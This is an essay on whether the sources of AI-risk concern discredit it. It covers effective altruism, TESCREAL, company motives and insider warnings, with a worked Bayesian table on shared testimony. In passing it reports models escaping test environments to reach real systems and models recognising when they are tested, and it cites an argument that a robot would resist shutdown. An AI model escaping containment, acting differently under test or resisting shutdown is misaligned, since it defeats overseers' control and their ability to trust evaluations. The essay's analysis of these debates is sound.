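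The community's defenders mostly argue that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers as long a delay in advanced AI as three years would be elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. The safety community stands out for its closed forum and small circle of donors rather than for skipping journals, since machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers online first. The need for speed is a weaker excuse for the forum and the donors.

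## Does the origin of the concern count for or against it?

In September 2026 the small circle of people behind AI safety became a political target. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views within about a day, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

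Within a week President Trump was calling the danger a hoax, and his officials were blaming effective altruism for the concern. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

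Later that month a memo about the movement's history circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. In it, a political adviser to Trump wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put Dario Amodei at the movement's foundation.

The adviser was partly right. Effective altruist donors paid for much of the movement's growth, and Amodei's sister Daniela married the man who ran the largest fund. But two Oxford philosophers founded effective altruism nine years after Yudkowsky's institute opened, and neither Amodei identifies as an effective altruist.

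Some critics attack the movement for holding the AI industry back, but others attack it from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it gave them an excuse to hoard wealth.

The history is worth arguing over because few people can judge for themselves whether a future machine would escape control, but most can follow a story about who is raising the alarm and why. Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit public anxiety before it leads to laws. If so, the attacks hadn't worked by late September, when a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

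Josh Marshall, a political journalist, was uneasy about the movement for a different reason. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published in Talking Points Memo, he admitted that he lacked the background to settle the technical questions. But he kept noticing how many of the people who predict disaster belong to the overlapping communities of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. He had just read in the *Wall Street Journal* that Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall considers the popular versions of these ideas absurd, and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many AI doomers believe them. He added that this doesn't mean AI is fine.

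### When does a belief's source matter?

Marshall was right to add that. A belief can come from a ridiculous source and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of how he thought of it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

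The source does matter when the belief itself is the evidence. If a smoke alarm goes off every day at noon, hearing it at noon today gives you no evidence either way about whether there is a fire, so you would have to go and look.

If the source of a belief would have produced it just as easily even if it were false, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for or against it.

The same test applies to denials of the danger. According to Nolan and Forlini, the Trump administration worries that if AI development slows, the US will lose ground to China and the stock market will fall. Its officials therefore have reason to call the danger a hoax whether or not it is one.

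The source of a concern matters much less when people give reasons that others can check. Steve Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off depends on an assumption about the robot's goals, which would be a gap no matter who made the argument. Much of the political dispute is about people because most of the public can rely only on testimony.

### Transhumanism and eugenics

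The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, have made the most ambitious argument from origin. In 2023, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, they coined the word TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that all seven movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenic ideals now drive the race to build general AI.

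Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history as two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word, and led to forced sterilisation. The second came with genetic engineering in the late twentieth century, when enthusiasts hoped that individuals would choose to improve themselves or their children. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society and wrote about transhumanism in 1957. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells the paper, draws on that writing.

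The later steps are well documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians' mailing list before they founded their institutes. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought this would happen too slowly to matter.

The usual reply is that Gebru and Torres exaggerate how much these groups have in common. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of their case. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because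 both believe in elections and free speech. A name for such shared assumptions can help an outsider.

Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes go further and liken the whole thesis to a conspiracy theory, which seems unfair to the documented parts of the history. Hughes also has a stake in the dispute, since he used to run the World Transhumanist Association. Even Globaia, which is sympathetic to Gebru and Torres, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

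Gebru and Torres are right about much of the movement's ancestry, but the warning and the technical field have other origins. Norbert Wiener's warning came from his work on automatic control and his fear of nuclear war. Weld and Etzioni, who taught a software agent to refuse harmful orders, were inspired by Asimov and used methods from research on planning.

The concern's origin is also better evidence about people's values than about the facts. Someone who inherits transhumanist ideals might not much mind if digital minds replaced humanity, or might care more about trillions of possible future people than about those alive today. Torres accuses longtermists of the second. Williams, who wants the AI industry stopped, makes a charge close to the first, that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI. These are fair criticisms of what people want, but we can't learn from them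 whether a very capable machine would obey its owners.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts of this kind. Anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever they thought of future generations. This argument works well if the estimated risk is substantial. If the risk were one in a billion, only someone who gave enormous weight to future people would make it a priority, but Brennan says hardly anyone who worries about AI bases that worry on odds that low.

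Gebru and Torres criticize the drive to build general AI more than the fear of AI. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, where it asks how general AI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres also make an argument unrelated to eugenics. Engineers can test a system with a specific use because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody has defined what general AI is supposed to do, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe.

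This is an argument about safety, and the movement's founders could accept much of it. Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does. The eugenics argument would not help the Trump administration, because it is an argument against the project that the administration's officials want to speed up.

### Did the companies invent the danger?

Another theory is that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The Associated Press mentions sceptics who think the companies issue these warnings to make their products seem all-powerful. Fear could also lead to rules that favour the largest companies, such as requiring a licence and months of testing for every powerful model, which many smaller rivals couldn't afford. Talk of a distant catastrophe might also distract people from harm that AI is already doing.

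The concern is older than the AI companies, so they can't have invented it. Wiener and Good had both published on it by 1965, and Yudkowsky's institute opened ten years before DeepMind and fifteen before OpenAI. It is more accurate to say that the concern helped create the companies, since Sam Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence ten months before OpenAI opened.

A company can still exploit a fear that it didn't invent. Altman used the fear of AI to pitch OpenAI to Musk, and Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million because of the same fear. When the fear began doesn't show whether executives are sincere today.

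Statements people make against their own interest are better evidence of that. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply to Coxon from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. A company is much less likely to want its own expert to announce this than to boast that its product is dangerously powerful, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public.

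Coxon's resignation also cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments took his advice. These facts are hard to reconcile with Sacks's suggestion that somebody arranged the resignation, at least if he meant the companies. Coxon may have wanted attention, and he got it, but his post was poor advertising for either company. While both were preparing to sell shares, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly, and that their researchers saw the danger clearly but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

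Some industry leaders also disagree that fear helps sell AI. Curi and Caputo report that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, are trying to spread a more positive message because the public is turning against the technology. Both companies make a great deal of money from AI.

The claim about favourable rules is harder to test, because an honest executive and a cynical one might both ask for regulation. In September Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all called for slower development, which would restrain their own companies but might also preserve their lead. Sacks believes both that major players benefit from the panic and that tougher rules would handicap the United States. He could be right on both counts if the rules hurt newcomers more than the leading companies. Testing this would require examining particular proposals to see whom each would burden.

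Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites writers on AI ethics who accuse companies of raising existential risk on purpose to distract from real problems. One critic, Meredith Whittaker, calls the risk a "ghost story". Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is in AI safety, points out that the charge assumes a fixed supply of attention. Publicity for one danger might instead make people take all the dangers of AI more seriously. He mentions a study which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the extinction warnings of 2023, and an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support action on AI ethics. He considers neither conclusive, but they make it doubtful that warning people about extinction would be an effective way to distract them from problems such as biased algorithms.

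Häggström then tries an argument from origin himself. The ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it, so he looks for psychological reasons why they reject it. He does at least set out that case first. Otherwise he would be judging the ethicists' view only by its origin, as Trump's officials do with the views of effective altruists.

### Are the builders independent witnesses?

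Defenders of the concern also argue from its source, saying that the danger must be real because the people who build AI fear it. Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat, and Mills describes Coxon as one of several people who have seen the most advanced AI up close.

People who build AI see models that the public can't, and many of them lose money or friends by speaking out. But their fear is evidence about those models only if the models caused it. A researcher who learned at 19 from a blog that AI would probably kill everyone, and then joined a laboratory, might have given the same warning without ever working there.

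A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. An engineer who judges the question for herself would warn you 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing her warning, you should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

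Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a second engineer reaches the same conclusion on his own, you multiply by four again and get 16 to 9, or 64%.

Now suppose that both engineers are repeating the same book, whose author was as good a judge as either of them would have been. Their two warnings then count as one, so the probability of danger stays at 31%. In an intermediate case, the second engineer copies the first engineer half the time and judges for himself the other half. There is then a 90% chance that he will agree with her warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, so his agreement multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5.

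| What you have heard | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One engineer who judged for herself | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two engineers who judged separately | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Two engineers, the second repeating the first half of the time | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Two engineers repeating one careful book | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two engineers repeating a book that would have warned of danger either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

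The warnings become worthless only in the last row, where the probability returns to 10%, not to zero. Witnesses who share a source may still be right, but they should be counted once, and the next step is to find out how good the source was. For AI, much of the source consists of published arguments by people such as Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which anyone can read and criticise.

Coxon and Hubinger probably fit the shared-source rows better than the row with two separate judges. Coxon came from London's rationalist scene, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. The companies also attracted people who were already worried, including many effective altruists. A laboratory that hires many worried people will have a worried staff no matter what its models are like.

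Rao (2026), the blogger who wrote *EA Safety*, has known the rationalist community for almost 20 years and has many friends in it, but doesn't share its basic ideas. He thinks it is pointless to ask who is officially an effective altruist, and prefers to ask who has "been formed by" the movement's ideas and methods. By that standard, denials of membership like the Amodeis' matter less. Rao also says that people with this background are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by saying 60% instead of 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself. If he is right, ten careful estimates from such people could all contain the same mistake, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

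Not every AI researcher who fears the technology they helped build fits this description. Geoffrey Hinton reasoned from his own field, and Yoshua Bengio resisted the movement's case for years before he changed his mind because of language models. Bengio still took part of his reasoning from the older argument, so he, at least, belongs near the middle of the table.

People who feared AI before they began building it can still report things that outsiders couldn't know. Coxon told Mills that models recognise when somebody is testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of the work. That observation comes from his work rather than from earlier writing about AI risk, and other researchers can check it. Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. These reports are stronger evidence than either man's fear of extinction, but they support the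 narrower conclusion that the leading companies are building systems they don't yet know how to control or test reliably.

The companies could find out how much their employees learn from working there by asking each new researcher to estimate the chance of a catastrophe on the first day and again a year later. If people who arrived unworried became much more worried than similar researchers elsewhere, the models or the work would be a likely cause. Colleagues might still have persuaded them, so it would help to ask what changed their minds.
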